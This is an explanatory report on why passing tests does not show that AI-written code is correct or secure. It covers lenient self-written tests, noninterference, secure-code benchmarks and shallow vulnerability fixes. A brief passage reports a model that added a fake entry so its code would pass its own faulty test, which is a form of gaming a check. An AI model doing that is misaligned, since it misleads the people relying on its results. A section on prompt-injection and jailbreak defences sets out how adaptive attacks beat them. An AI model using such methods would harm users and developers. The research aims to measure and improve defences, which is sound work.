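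In 80 of the 166 issues the agent failed to resolve, its test was valid but too lenient, so a wrong fix passed. In the paper's example, a bug in SymPy left out brackets when printing certain fractions, which changed their meaning. One AI-written test checks only that the output differs from the known wrong text, so a patch can pass by rewriting the formula without fixing the faulty printing code.

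Self-written tests can still help. Writing a test along with the fix raised the share of issues the agent resolved by three points, to 61.7%. In a related experiment, the agent was given tests written by other AI tools. Tests that rejected most wrong fixes raised its success rate by 8.5 points, lenient ones made no difference, and those that rejected the correct fix lowered it by 3.6 points. The researchers propose that the agent write the test before it attempts a fix, then strengthen the test until it rejects deliberately wrong versions of the fix. This resolved 69.4% of issues, eight points more than writing the test and fix together.

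### Would a different author help?

A second agent could instead write the tests without seeing the first agent's code. This removes one source of shared errors, because the second agent can't copy a mistake from code it hasn't read. But both agents still work from the same request, and both may find the same parts of it difficult.

A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson shows how strong this effect can be among people. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and some versions failed on the same inputs. A likely reason is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so programmers make mistakes on the same ones even when they work separately.

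The experiment compared programs with each other, but the same reasoning applies to a program and its tests. To work out an expected result, a tester has to solve the same problem as the programmer, at least for that input, and can go wrong at the same point. If both make the same mistake, the test passes. If they make different mistakes on the same input, the test fails and somebody investigates, so a separate author is still useful. How much this helps depends on how different the two authors are. The students had different teachers and habits, whereas two agents that run on the same model rely on the same training when they guess what an unclear request means.

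## Why can a system pass its security tests and still be open to attack?

Even a tester who works independently of the agent mostly chooses inputs that ordinary users might supply. An attacker can try inputs that no ordinary user would, and needs only one that works.

A functional requirement can often tolerate a failure on some rare input, but a security requirement has to hold for every input an attacker can find. Suppose a shop lets customers download their invoices. If the download fails for one customer in a million, the shop can apologise and email the invoice. But if one request in a million lets someone download another customer's invoice, an attacker who works out which one can repeat it at will.

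### One bad input among 2^64

Suppose the shop gives each signed-in user a random 64-bit number, which the user's browser sends with every request. While tracking down a bug, an agent adds a shortcut that treats one particular number as the administrator's, and leaves it in the code:

```python
def user_for(session):
    if session == 0x5C1E9A4470B3D26F:
        return ADMIN
    return sessions.get(session)
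```

If only one value of a 64-bit input triggers a flaw, an attacker who finds that value by reading the code needs one request to exploit it. A tester trying values at random is very unlikely to find it, because there are 2^64 possible values, or about 18 quintillion. A billion random tries have a chance of about 5 in 10^11 of including it, and trying every value at a billion per second would take 585 years.

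If a billion random tests all pass, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three random inputs in a billion fail. The true rate is far lower. This doesn't protect the shop, because the attacker won't choose the number at random.

A coverage report would help here by showing that the line that returns `ADMIN` never ran. But many flaws are in lines that the tests do run. The invoice function had full coverage, and a calculation that overflows for a single value would also have full coverage if the tests ran it with other values.

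Attackers can often read the code. Many programs are open source, and others run on customers' own computers, where anyone can take them apart. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works, so that a system can't pass a test just because the attacker doesn't understand it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces this convention to an 1883 work by Kerckhoffs. Even without the code, an attacker can do much better than chance, as Ben did by changing the invoice number.

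### Leaks that no single run can reveal

Random testing might at least stumble on the bad session number, and a single run would then expose it. Some security flaws don't show up in any single run. Suppose the shop checks passwords with this function:

```python
def check(secret, guess):
    if len(guess) != len(secret):
        return False
    for i in range(len(secret)):
        if guess[i] != secret[i]:
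            return False
    return True
```

The function always gives the right answer, so it would pass a test of every possible guess. But it stops at the first wrong character, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right.

If the password has eight lowercase letters, an attacker can try each possible first letter, keep the one that takes longest to check, and then repeat this for each remaining letter. That takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, compared with up to 26^8, or about 209 billion, for someone who sees only whether each guess is right. Real timings are noisy, but even if the attacker has to repeat every guess 10,000 times to average out the noise, about two million attempts are enough.

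Well-run sites block this simple version of the attack by limiting login attempts and storing passwords only in scrambled form. But programmers can make the same mistake with other secrets, such as the keys that programs use to identify themselves. Python's standard library includes a comparison function designed to avoid this mistake.

A function that checks a password guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch can leak information through its running time. A tester who times one run won't find the leak, because no particular time is wrong. The tester has to compare two runs that use the same guess but different passwords. With the guess "pppppppp", the function makes two comparisons if the password is "password" and one if it is "sunshine". It rejects the guess both times, so the extra time must come from the difference in passwords.

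The usual name for the requirement at stake is *noninterference*: secret inputs must make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Dardinier and Müller (2023), in *Hyper Hoare Logic*, give the standard version for deterministic programs, meaning those that always do the same thing when given the same inputs. For any two runs r₁ and r₂:

public inputs of r₁ = public inputs of r₂ ⇒ public outputs of r₁ = public outputs of r₂

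The definition covers the password leak only if the time taken counts as a public output. It also needs an exception, because any password check has to reveal whether a guess is right, and that depends on the secret. A workable rule for the shop is that two runs with the same guess and the same answer must take the same time.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such requirements. It defines a trace as the record of a single run, and treats a system as the set T of all its possible traces. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are acceptable (T ⊆ P). Access control is an ordinary property, so one run in which Ben receives Ana's invoice is enough to show a violation.

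A *hyperproperty* is a set H of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of its possible runs. A system whose set of runs is T satisfies the hyperproperty if T ∈ H. A requirement can therefore depend on how runs relate to each other. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in others. A requirement that the average response time over all runs stay below one second is also a hyperproperty, since a single slow run doesn't necessarily violate it.

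Many program-checking tools can't express these requirements because their underlying logic describes one run of a program at a time. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) point this out in *A temporal logic of security* and propose an extension that can refer to several runs.

### How many runs does it take?

Two runs are enough to prove that a deterministic program violates noninterference, but some other requirements need more. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k pieces and must never output all of them, even across separate runs. If there are five pieces and each run outputs one, no set of four runs can reveal a violation.

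When a fixed number of runs can prove a violation, testers can run several copies of the program side by side with different secrets and compare the outputs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this turns the requirement into an ordinary property of the combined system. It also avoids part of the oracle problem, because testers only need to know that the outputs should match, not what the right output is.

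However, someone still has to choose which secrets to test. Dardinier and Müller describe a program that outputs 1 if a secret number is positive and 0 otherwise. Trying one positive and one negative secret is enough to reveal the leak. But a program that leaks only when the secret has one particular 64-bit value is as hard to catch by random testing as the administrator's session number.

Programs that use randomness are even harder. Suppose the shop adds a random whole number, positive or negative and of any size, to its daily sales figure before publishing it, so that competitors can't learn the real one. Two runs with the same sales figure will usually give different outputs, so the program fails the two-run definition even though nobody can work out the sales from what it publishes.

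*Generalised noninterference* allows for this. It requires that, for any two runs, there is a possible third run with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. In the shop's case, every published number must be possible whatever the real sales were.

Now suppose a bug makes the random number always even. Anyone who sees the program publish an odd number then knows that the shop sold an odd number of items, so the program violates the requirement. A tester sets the sales to 7, runs the program a million times and sees only odd numbers. In another run, with sales of 10, the program publishes 12. Generalised noninterference requires that a run with sales of 7 could also publish 12. The tester has never seen such a run but can't rule out that the next one will publish 12.

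Any finite set of observed runs could likewise have come from a system that satisfies the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider prove this for a whole family of such requirements, and Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, note that no fixed number of runs can serve as a counterexample to generalised noninterference.

In practice, a million odd numbers in a row would convince anyone that something was wrong. Reading the code would settle the question, because the code determines which runs are possible. Dardinier and Müller designed a logic that can prove such violations. The requirement is also weaker than it sounds. A program that published the true sales figure 99 times out of 100, and a random number otherwise, would satisfy it because every output would remain possible, but competitors would still learn almost everything.

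In another example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program chooses at random between outputting 0, outputting 1 and outputting a secret bit, so it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Someone then changes the program so that it always outputs the secret bit. The new version does nothing the old one couldn't have done, so a regression test that accepts any output the old version could give will pass, even though the change has removed the randomness that hid the secret.

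### Testing a defence with known attacks

Attackers can also target AI models directly. In a *prompt injection*, they hide instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If the shop's support agent can issue refunds, a customer might hide instructions in an email to get a refund they aren't owed. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get a model to provide something its developer wants it to refuse. Developers have proposed many defences against both, and usually test them against a fixed set of known attacks.

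Testing a defence against existing attacks is a form of exploit replay, and a pass shows that those attacks no longer work. But people wrote them to beat other systems, before the defence existed. A defence can score perfectly by recognising their typical wording, much as SpecBench's fake compiler recognised its test programs.

An *adaptive attack* is one designed for a particular defence. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know how the defence works and for attackers who keep refining their attempts after seeing the results. Both senses can apply to the same attacker.

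Researchers met the same problem earlier with image recognition. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recalls that many defences against deceptively altered images did well against fixed attacks but failed in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted the attacks to them. Two years later, another group broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. When inventors fail to break their own defence, they may not have tried hard enough.

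### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported near-zero success rates for attacks. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and refined the attacks using feedback from the defended system. Most attacks were automated, but people also attacked some of the defences in a contest. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

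| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or rearranged instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
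| A hidden check the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Adaptive attacks often succeeded far more frequently than fixed ones. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the adaptive attack reached 96%. Knowing how the defence worked helped but wasn't essential, as the automated attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without that information and in 95% with it.

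Over 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. The researchers didn't limit the attackers' computing power, and those attacking filters could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best. But all 12 defences had looked much stronger in their original tests, and the attackers' advantages can't explain why those tests revealed so little of the weakness.

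### Results from 2026

Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker, which didn't know which defence it faced, could see only whether each attempt had succeeded, and had six rounds to improve. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, fixed attacks against the PIGuard defence never succeeded, but adaptive ones succeeded in 28.0% of cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only from zero to 4.6%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50% on a small model, against defences that had done well on fixed attacks.

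A defence can also appear effective because the underlying model already resists the attacks. When Ma and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, so almost any defence tested on that model would appear to work.

The attacks' success also depended on how fully the user specified the task. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, and in 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". In the second situation, the agent is supposed to follow instructions it finds, so a filter has little basis for telling the attacker's instructions from the user's.

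Defences that don't rely on recognising an attack did better. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL and ROPE, which track where each piece of data came from and restrict what untrusted data can influence, resisted attacks well. This approach is close to noninterference, but it aims to stop untrusted text from affecting important actions rather than secrets from affecting public outputs. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks more than any other defence. ROPE reduced that success by at most seven percentage points, though it shares authors with the study.

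Two smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which restricts the actions an agent can take. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tried only one handmade attack on one small model, and they say this doesn't establish that Progent is robust. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, whereas a filter in ordinary program code that checked replies before users saw them leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three doesn't give a general failure rate here, because all those attacks came from one automated attacker.

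An attacker's persistence matters as much as skill. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, in which an automated attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The rate rises more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent, probably because some cases are much harder to attack than others. Someone who knew only the single-attempt figure would still badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

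*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from a larger public contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because contestants could see the agent's whole conversation before they attacked, which real attackers usually can't.

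Newer models resist these attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in that contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These models may have become secure in general, or only against those attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set AI attackers of increasing ability against several models in 100 scenarios. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted three weaker attackers in all 100 when they were limited to 150 attempts per scenario. By the rule of three, that result puts the attackers' success rate below about 3%. But when Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios under the same limit, and in 34 when it could make up to 320 attempts. The defending model and the scenarios were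 the same throughout, so the 3% bound held only for attackers like the three weaker ones.

The experiment probably overstates the danger to Google's customers. The researchers turned off the company's defences outside the model, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure. A model might follow an instruction like that and still refuse a damaging one. A version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios when the outer defences were on and the target was an older Gemini model, while an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2.

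A system can also pass a security test because the attack was weak. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and reports testing it with an automated adaptive attack. The attack never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from and couldn't improve. The paper doesn't treat this failed search as evidence of robustness, and claims only that the defence works against fixed attacks.

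### Doesn't testing find plenty of vulnerabilities?

Security testing finds real flaws. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues produced 8,648 successful attacks, which the organisers shared with the companies whose models were affected. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, finds flaws in ordinary software too. Each discovery proves that a flaw exists, and fixing it properly stops anyone from using it again.

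Dijkstra said that testing can't show that a program has no bugs left, and the same is true of security flaws. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Finding many flaws can even be a bad sign, as an early failure was for Littlewood and Wright's reactor software. Testers who find 9 of a program's 10 flaws leave attackers only one to look for. Finding 900 of 10,000 takes far more work but leaves 9,100, so the program is hardly any more difficult to attack.

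Testers rarely know how many flaws a system has, but they can watch whether new ones become harder to find. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on every model kept accumulating roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The contestants were therefore nowhere near running out of attacks that worked. The number of different flaws may still be limited, because many of these attacks were probably variations on a few ideas and nobody was fixing the models during the contest.

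A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having. In the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, 11.1% of submissions (about one in 9) succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the MELON defence, and 0.4% (about one in 250) succeeded with it. If every failed attempt might alert the shop, 250 attempts could be too many for most attackers. But if attackers can practise on their own copy of the system, the shop may see only the attempt that succeeds.

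## How often is AI-written code that works insecure?

To measure how often coding agents write insecure code, researchers usually start with a security flaw found in a real program. They remove the flawed part, have an agent rewrite it from a description of what it should do, and then attack the result. On these benchmarks, about half to four-fifths of the best agents' working programs were insecure. But when researchers gave a recent agent short, self-contained functions to write, only 8% of the working ones were insecure.

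### LSCBench

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks in seven programming languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of the vulnerabilities, 115 were already public, and the other 35 came from private Java programs at companies where the project's five security experts work. Each vulnerability became three tasks of increasing size. The agent rewrites only the functions that contained the flaw in the first task, the whole files containing those functions in the second, and a larger part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines, in the third.

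An AI model wrote the specifications without seeing the fixes, and described only what the code has to do. A second AI reviewer and the experts then compared every statement with the fix and changed any that revealed the fix or required the flawed design. Each specification therefore fits both the flawed program and the repaired one. The agent can run the project and write its own tests, but it never sees the tests used to grade its work. On average, about 11 of those tests check that the code works, and about seven others carry out the attack on the running program.

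The researchers rewrote the tests for the public vulnerabilities because many existing security tests only searched the source code for certain words. An agent could have passed them by putting those words in a comment. To make sure the new tests didn't share this weakness, the researchers pasted each fix into the flawed program as comments and dropped any task whose tests then passed.

Six models attempted each task once. They wrote working code for between 73.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 91.3% (Kimi-K3) of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best overall, but it wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks for only 25.1% of tasks, compared with 24.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and only 16.4% for Kimi-K3. Of Claude Fable 5's 410 working programs, 297 were open to attack. Across the six models, between 72% and 82% of each model's working programs were insecure.

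An agent that avoided a flaw once often failed to avoid it again. Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of the task for 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities. Larger tasks didn't make security worse, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding design, which makes it more likely to repeat the original mistake. The experts also examined 20 failures by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's own code, including the vulnerability, apparently from memory.

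### Good habits and unstated rules

In one task, models write the part of a Java program that connects a disk by running a system command with file paths entered by users. Claude Fable 5's code passed each path to the command as a separate item. The code from Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the command and paths into one line of text and gave it to the shell. The shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, so an attacker can add another command by entering a path that contains a semicolon. All three versions passed the same 12 functional tests.

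Kimi-K3 was more thorough in a task to import settings from a user-uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. But it read the settings with a function that lets whoever made the archive create arbitrary Java objects on the server, and none of its checks used a malicious archive. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

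How often the six models avoided a flaw depended heavily on its type:

| Type of flaw | Vulnerabilities | Attempts that were both working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array | 24 | 34.3% |
| Unsafe file paths and uploads | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection, where the program runs an attacker's input as a command or code | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 7 | 19.0% |
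| Missing or faulty access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Missing checks and limits on input | 16 | 14.6% |
| Fetching things for an attacker that the server should refuse to fetch | 7 | 2.4% |
| Revealing data that should stay hidden | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu, Ge and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each defence requires. A programmer who writes a loop carefully will check where the array ends, whether or not anyone mentions security. But a programmer can't tell from the code alone which data a reply may contain or which addresses a server may contact. Someone has to set that policy, and the specification doesn't include one. For the last two rows of the table, the six models succeeded in only 4 of 270 attempts.

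The explanation fits those two rows better than the rest. Access control also depends on rules about who may do what, yet the models got it right in 18% of attempts. Seven of those vulnerabilities have the same kind of flaw as the invoice function. The agents' code worked in 98% of attempts at those tasks and was also secure in 20%. The models almost never avoided one kind of injection, in which the program runs an attacker's input as code (4.9%), although preventing it takes no special knowledge of the owner's wishes.

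LocalAI, a program for running AI models, shows how hard an unstated policy can be to guess. One of its functions fetches a file from an address the user supplies, which can point to a file on the server's own disk. All six models wrote a version that reads any file there, including the system's list of user accounts. The fix by LocalAI's developers allows only files inside the folder where the program keeps its models.

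Hardly anyone would want strangers to read the list of accounts, so a careful programmer should have noticed that some limit on access was missing. Choosing the right limit is harder, and the agents couldn't ask a person because the researchers had turned off the tools for doing so. For flaws like this one, the low scores partly reflect what the request left out.

### SusVibes and SecureVibeBench

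Older models did similarly poorly on two earlier benchmarks. Both benchmarks are named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI model and accepting the code with little or no review.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SusVibes, first released in December 2025, which now contains 186 feature requests for open-source Python projects. In each case, a human developer had first written the feature with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. The researchers tested Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, each in three agent programs. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent wrote working code most often, on 57.0% of tasks, but only 11.8% of its attempts both worked and were secure. Gemini 3 Pro did both most often, at 12.9%.

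One of the failures was a timing leak in Claude 4 Sonnet's rewrite of the Django function that checks a user's password. Django's secure version takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable password. Claude's version returned immediately when there was no usable password, so an attacker could use the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to put agents in the same position as the developer who made the original mistake. SusVibes starts from the code just before the fix, which may come years after the mistake. Chen and colleagues searched each project's history for the change that introduced the vulnerability, and confirmed it by checking that the exploit failed just before the change and worked just after it. They kept 105 such changes, all involving memory errors in C or C++.

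Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The best combination was again SWE-agent with a Claude model, this time Sonnet 4.5. It wrote working code for 46.7% of tasks, and code that was also secure for 23.8%. The test was strict because they also ran an automated checker, Semgrep, and didn't count a change as secure if it triggered a new warning. When they inspected 120 of the flagged programs, about half were harmless.

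### Why do the rates differ so much?

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) got a very different result in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*. They had the agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, attempt 48 tasks five times each. They asked it to check that its code compiled and behaved as specified, but didn't mention security. The code was secure in 87.1% of the 240 attempts, and both working and secure in 86.7%.

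The table shows one leading system from each study. The last column gives the insecure share of its working programs.

| Study | Tasks | System | Working | Working and secure | Working code that was insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Mamun and Uddin | 48 single functions | Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 105 changes to C and C++ projects | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49%, including code that was only suspicious |
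| Wu, Ge and colleagues | 450 tasks in seven languages | Claude Code, Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 186 features for Python projects | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |

No model appears in more than one of these studies, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the gap comes from the models. The choice of model clearly matters. Al Mamun and Uddin took their 48 functions from a set of 119, and on the full set, four smaller open models wrote working and secure code in 49% to 55% of attempts when given only the task, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in 81%. But Claude Fable 5 is also a leading model, so its 25% can't be due to a weak model.

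The tasks are probably a bigger reason. The 119 functions come from a benchmark called CWEval, where a typical solution is about ten lines long and the dangerous input is one of the function's few arguments. Some tasks also state the policy. One requires the function to keep redirects within example.com, so the agent doesn't need to guess which addresses to allow. For LSCBench, by contrast, the researchers ranked public vulnerabilities by the size of the project and of the fix, and favoured the hardest. Length alone doesn't seem to make its tasks difficult, since solutions to the longest ones were no less secure than solutions to the shortest.

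The studies also define "secure" differently. LSCBench counts a program as secure if it withstands attacks on the one flaw its task is based on, even if it has several others. SecureVibeBench's automated checker also looks for new flaws, but rejects some harmless code. SusVibes uses security tests that came with the original fixes, and its researchers had to revise some that accepted only one defence.

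A team can't use any of these rates to estimate how much of its ordinary code is insecure, because every task involves a decision that affects security, and most are based on a real developer's mistake. Many everyday changes, such as rewording a button, involve no such decision. If, hypothetically, one change in 50 did, and an agent got 72% of those wrong, about 1.4% of its changes would introduce a vulnerability. None of the four studies measured how often real changes involve one of these decisions.

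### What changes when the request mentions security?

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code that works and has no plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
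| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, adding the sentence improved security while barely changing the share of working code. The improvement also shows that these models could already avoid many of the flaws they had left in, but didn't until asked. Most of their programs were still insecure, though, and they almost never withheld the right data or refused the right addresses. Those choices depend on the owner's policy, which a general request for security doesn't specify.

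More specific security advice helped only modestly. The main SusVibes runs already included a general reminder about security. In a further experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid in each task. Its combined score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while its share of working code fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to predict the likely flaws itself, its combined score was 14.5%, but its share of working code fell to 50.0%. It named about seven types of flaw per task and still often missed the relevant one.

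Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar trade-off. When Al Mamun and Uddin asked it for secure code, the share of its attempts that were secure rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The combined score therefore rose by only about one point, to 87.9%.

Extra caution can break code, as it did with a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The model had to write code that stores user-supplied values for the headers of a web response, the lines of information that come before the page itself. Its first version accepted any text, so an attacker could include a line break and add their own headers. After the researchers gave the model descriptions of common security weaknesses, its new version blocked line breaks but also allowed only one language in a language setting. Browsers often send a list of several languages, which the new version rejected.

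Al Mamun and Uddin designed SecGent to avoid this trade-off. It searches a public catalogue of 944 weaknesses for the five most relevant to the task and adds them to the request. It also has the model write one functional test and one security test before writing any code. If the code fails either test, the model tries to repair it, and the system keeps a repair only if it makes a failing test pass without causing the other to fail. With Sonnet 5.5, 93.3% of attempts at the 48 tasks produced code that both worked and was secure.

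Most of the improvements from SecGent's repair step came from restoring functions that didn't work, and few from fixing a security flaw alone. The model's tests were sometimes wrong. For a task to list the contents of a folder, the model wrote a test that also required the folder's own name in the list. The original code was correct but failed this test, so the model added a fake entry to pass it.

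### Do human programmers do any better?

None of these studies gave the same tasks to human programmers under the same conditions. The original developers aren't a fair comparison, because the benchmarks based on past vulnerabilities include only tasks that a developer got wrong. The developers' success rate on those benchmarks is therefore zero by design, and an agent that secures a quarter of the tasks will beat it.

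Chen and colleagues offer a partial comparison with human developers. In 4.9% of all agents' attempts, the code worked and avoided the known vulnerability but triggered a new warning from the automated checker. The figure fell to 2.6% when the researchers ignored problems that the human developer's version also had. This suggests that people introduce some of the same problems, though less often. But the numbers are small, and about half of such warnings are false alarms.

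There is better evidence about how people fix vulnerabilities. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) examined the official fixes for 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. For 40 of them, it demonstrated an attack that worked both before and after the fix.

### Fixes that leave another way in

People and AI tools usually test a security fix by running the known attack again (*exploit replay*) and running the project's regression tests. A fix can pass both and still leave the vulnerability open to a slightly different attack.

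Iranmanesh and colleagues describe an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder", and the library would write the file outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016, the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the path of the chosen folder. The known attack stopped working. But the check compared the paths letter by letter:

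```text
/tmp/x/target            the chosen folder
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f     a file in a different folder
```

The second path begins with the whole of the first, so the library accepted it. An attacker only had to name the file `../target_EVIL/f`. The developers fixed this in 2025 by adding a slash to the end of the chosen folder's path before the comparison. For the nine years before that, anyone who replayed the original attack would have concluded that the problem was gone.

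AI-written fixes often have gaps like this. Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent write a fix and another attack it, both using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In 41 of 101 runs, after a fix had blocked the original exploit, the attacker found another that worked against the same vulnerability. Some of these may have been variations on the first attack.

The researchers then had the first agent improve its fix and the second agent attack it again, for up to four rounds. After regression checks and a review by two people, they accepted the final fix for 98 of the 101 vulnerabilities. But 22 of those 98 fixes let through at least one attack that the official fix stops and that neither agent had seen.

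A fix can also be too narrow because it treats the symptom. Suppose a program miscalculates the length of an incoming message, then crashes when it displays text beyond the message's end. A programmer could stop the crash by making the display code skip any message whose length looks wrong. But the program may also use the wrong length when it saves or forwards the message, so the calculation itself needs to be corrected.

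In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written fixes treat only the symptom. They tested OpenAI's Codex and their own system, Kumushi, on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, with both systems using GPT-5.2. For each vulnerability, Kumushi generates many variations of the exploit, records which functions run before each crash, and gives the model a short list of the most suspicious functions.

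Together, the two systems wrote 349 fixes that passed exploit replay and the project's tests. The researchers then fuzzed each repaired program for 12 hours, starting from the original exploit, and found inputs that still crashed 44 of them. Three people with security research experience examined the remaining 305 fixes without knowing which system had written each one. By majority vote, they judged that 57 (18.7%) treated only the symptom. Together with the 44 that crashed, this means about 29% of the fixes that passed the usual checks were inadequate.

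The reviewers didn't have to produce a working attack, so some of the 57 may be safe in practice. They still found a difference between the two systems that the automatic checks had missed. Codex and Kumushi had almost the same number of fixes left after fuzzing, 153 and 152, but the reviewers judged 34 of Codex's superficial and only 23 of Kumushi's. Where both systems had a fix for the same vulnerability, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and had no preference in 37. Kumushi cost about $4 per vulnerability and Codex less than $1.

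### Fixes that block legitimate users

The easiest way to stop an attack is to remove the feature it uses. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. One of its functions converted the name of a file type to a number and used that number as a position in a list, without checking that the position existed. A malicious name could therefore make the program write past the end of the list.

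The developers' fix rejects numbers that are too large. An incorrect version of the fix rejects every name that the program successfully converts, including the malicious one, so the exploit no longer works. But it also rejects valid names, so the program can't create the files that people need. The incorrect version passed the project's tests because none of them checked that a valid name produces a file.

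Sarker and Lahiri created this patch and 495 other wrong ones by automatically planting small errors in developers' fixes. Exploit replay exposed 245 of the 496 but missed the other 251, because they stopped the known attack. These counts don't measure how often real fixes go wrong, since a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent would make.

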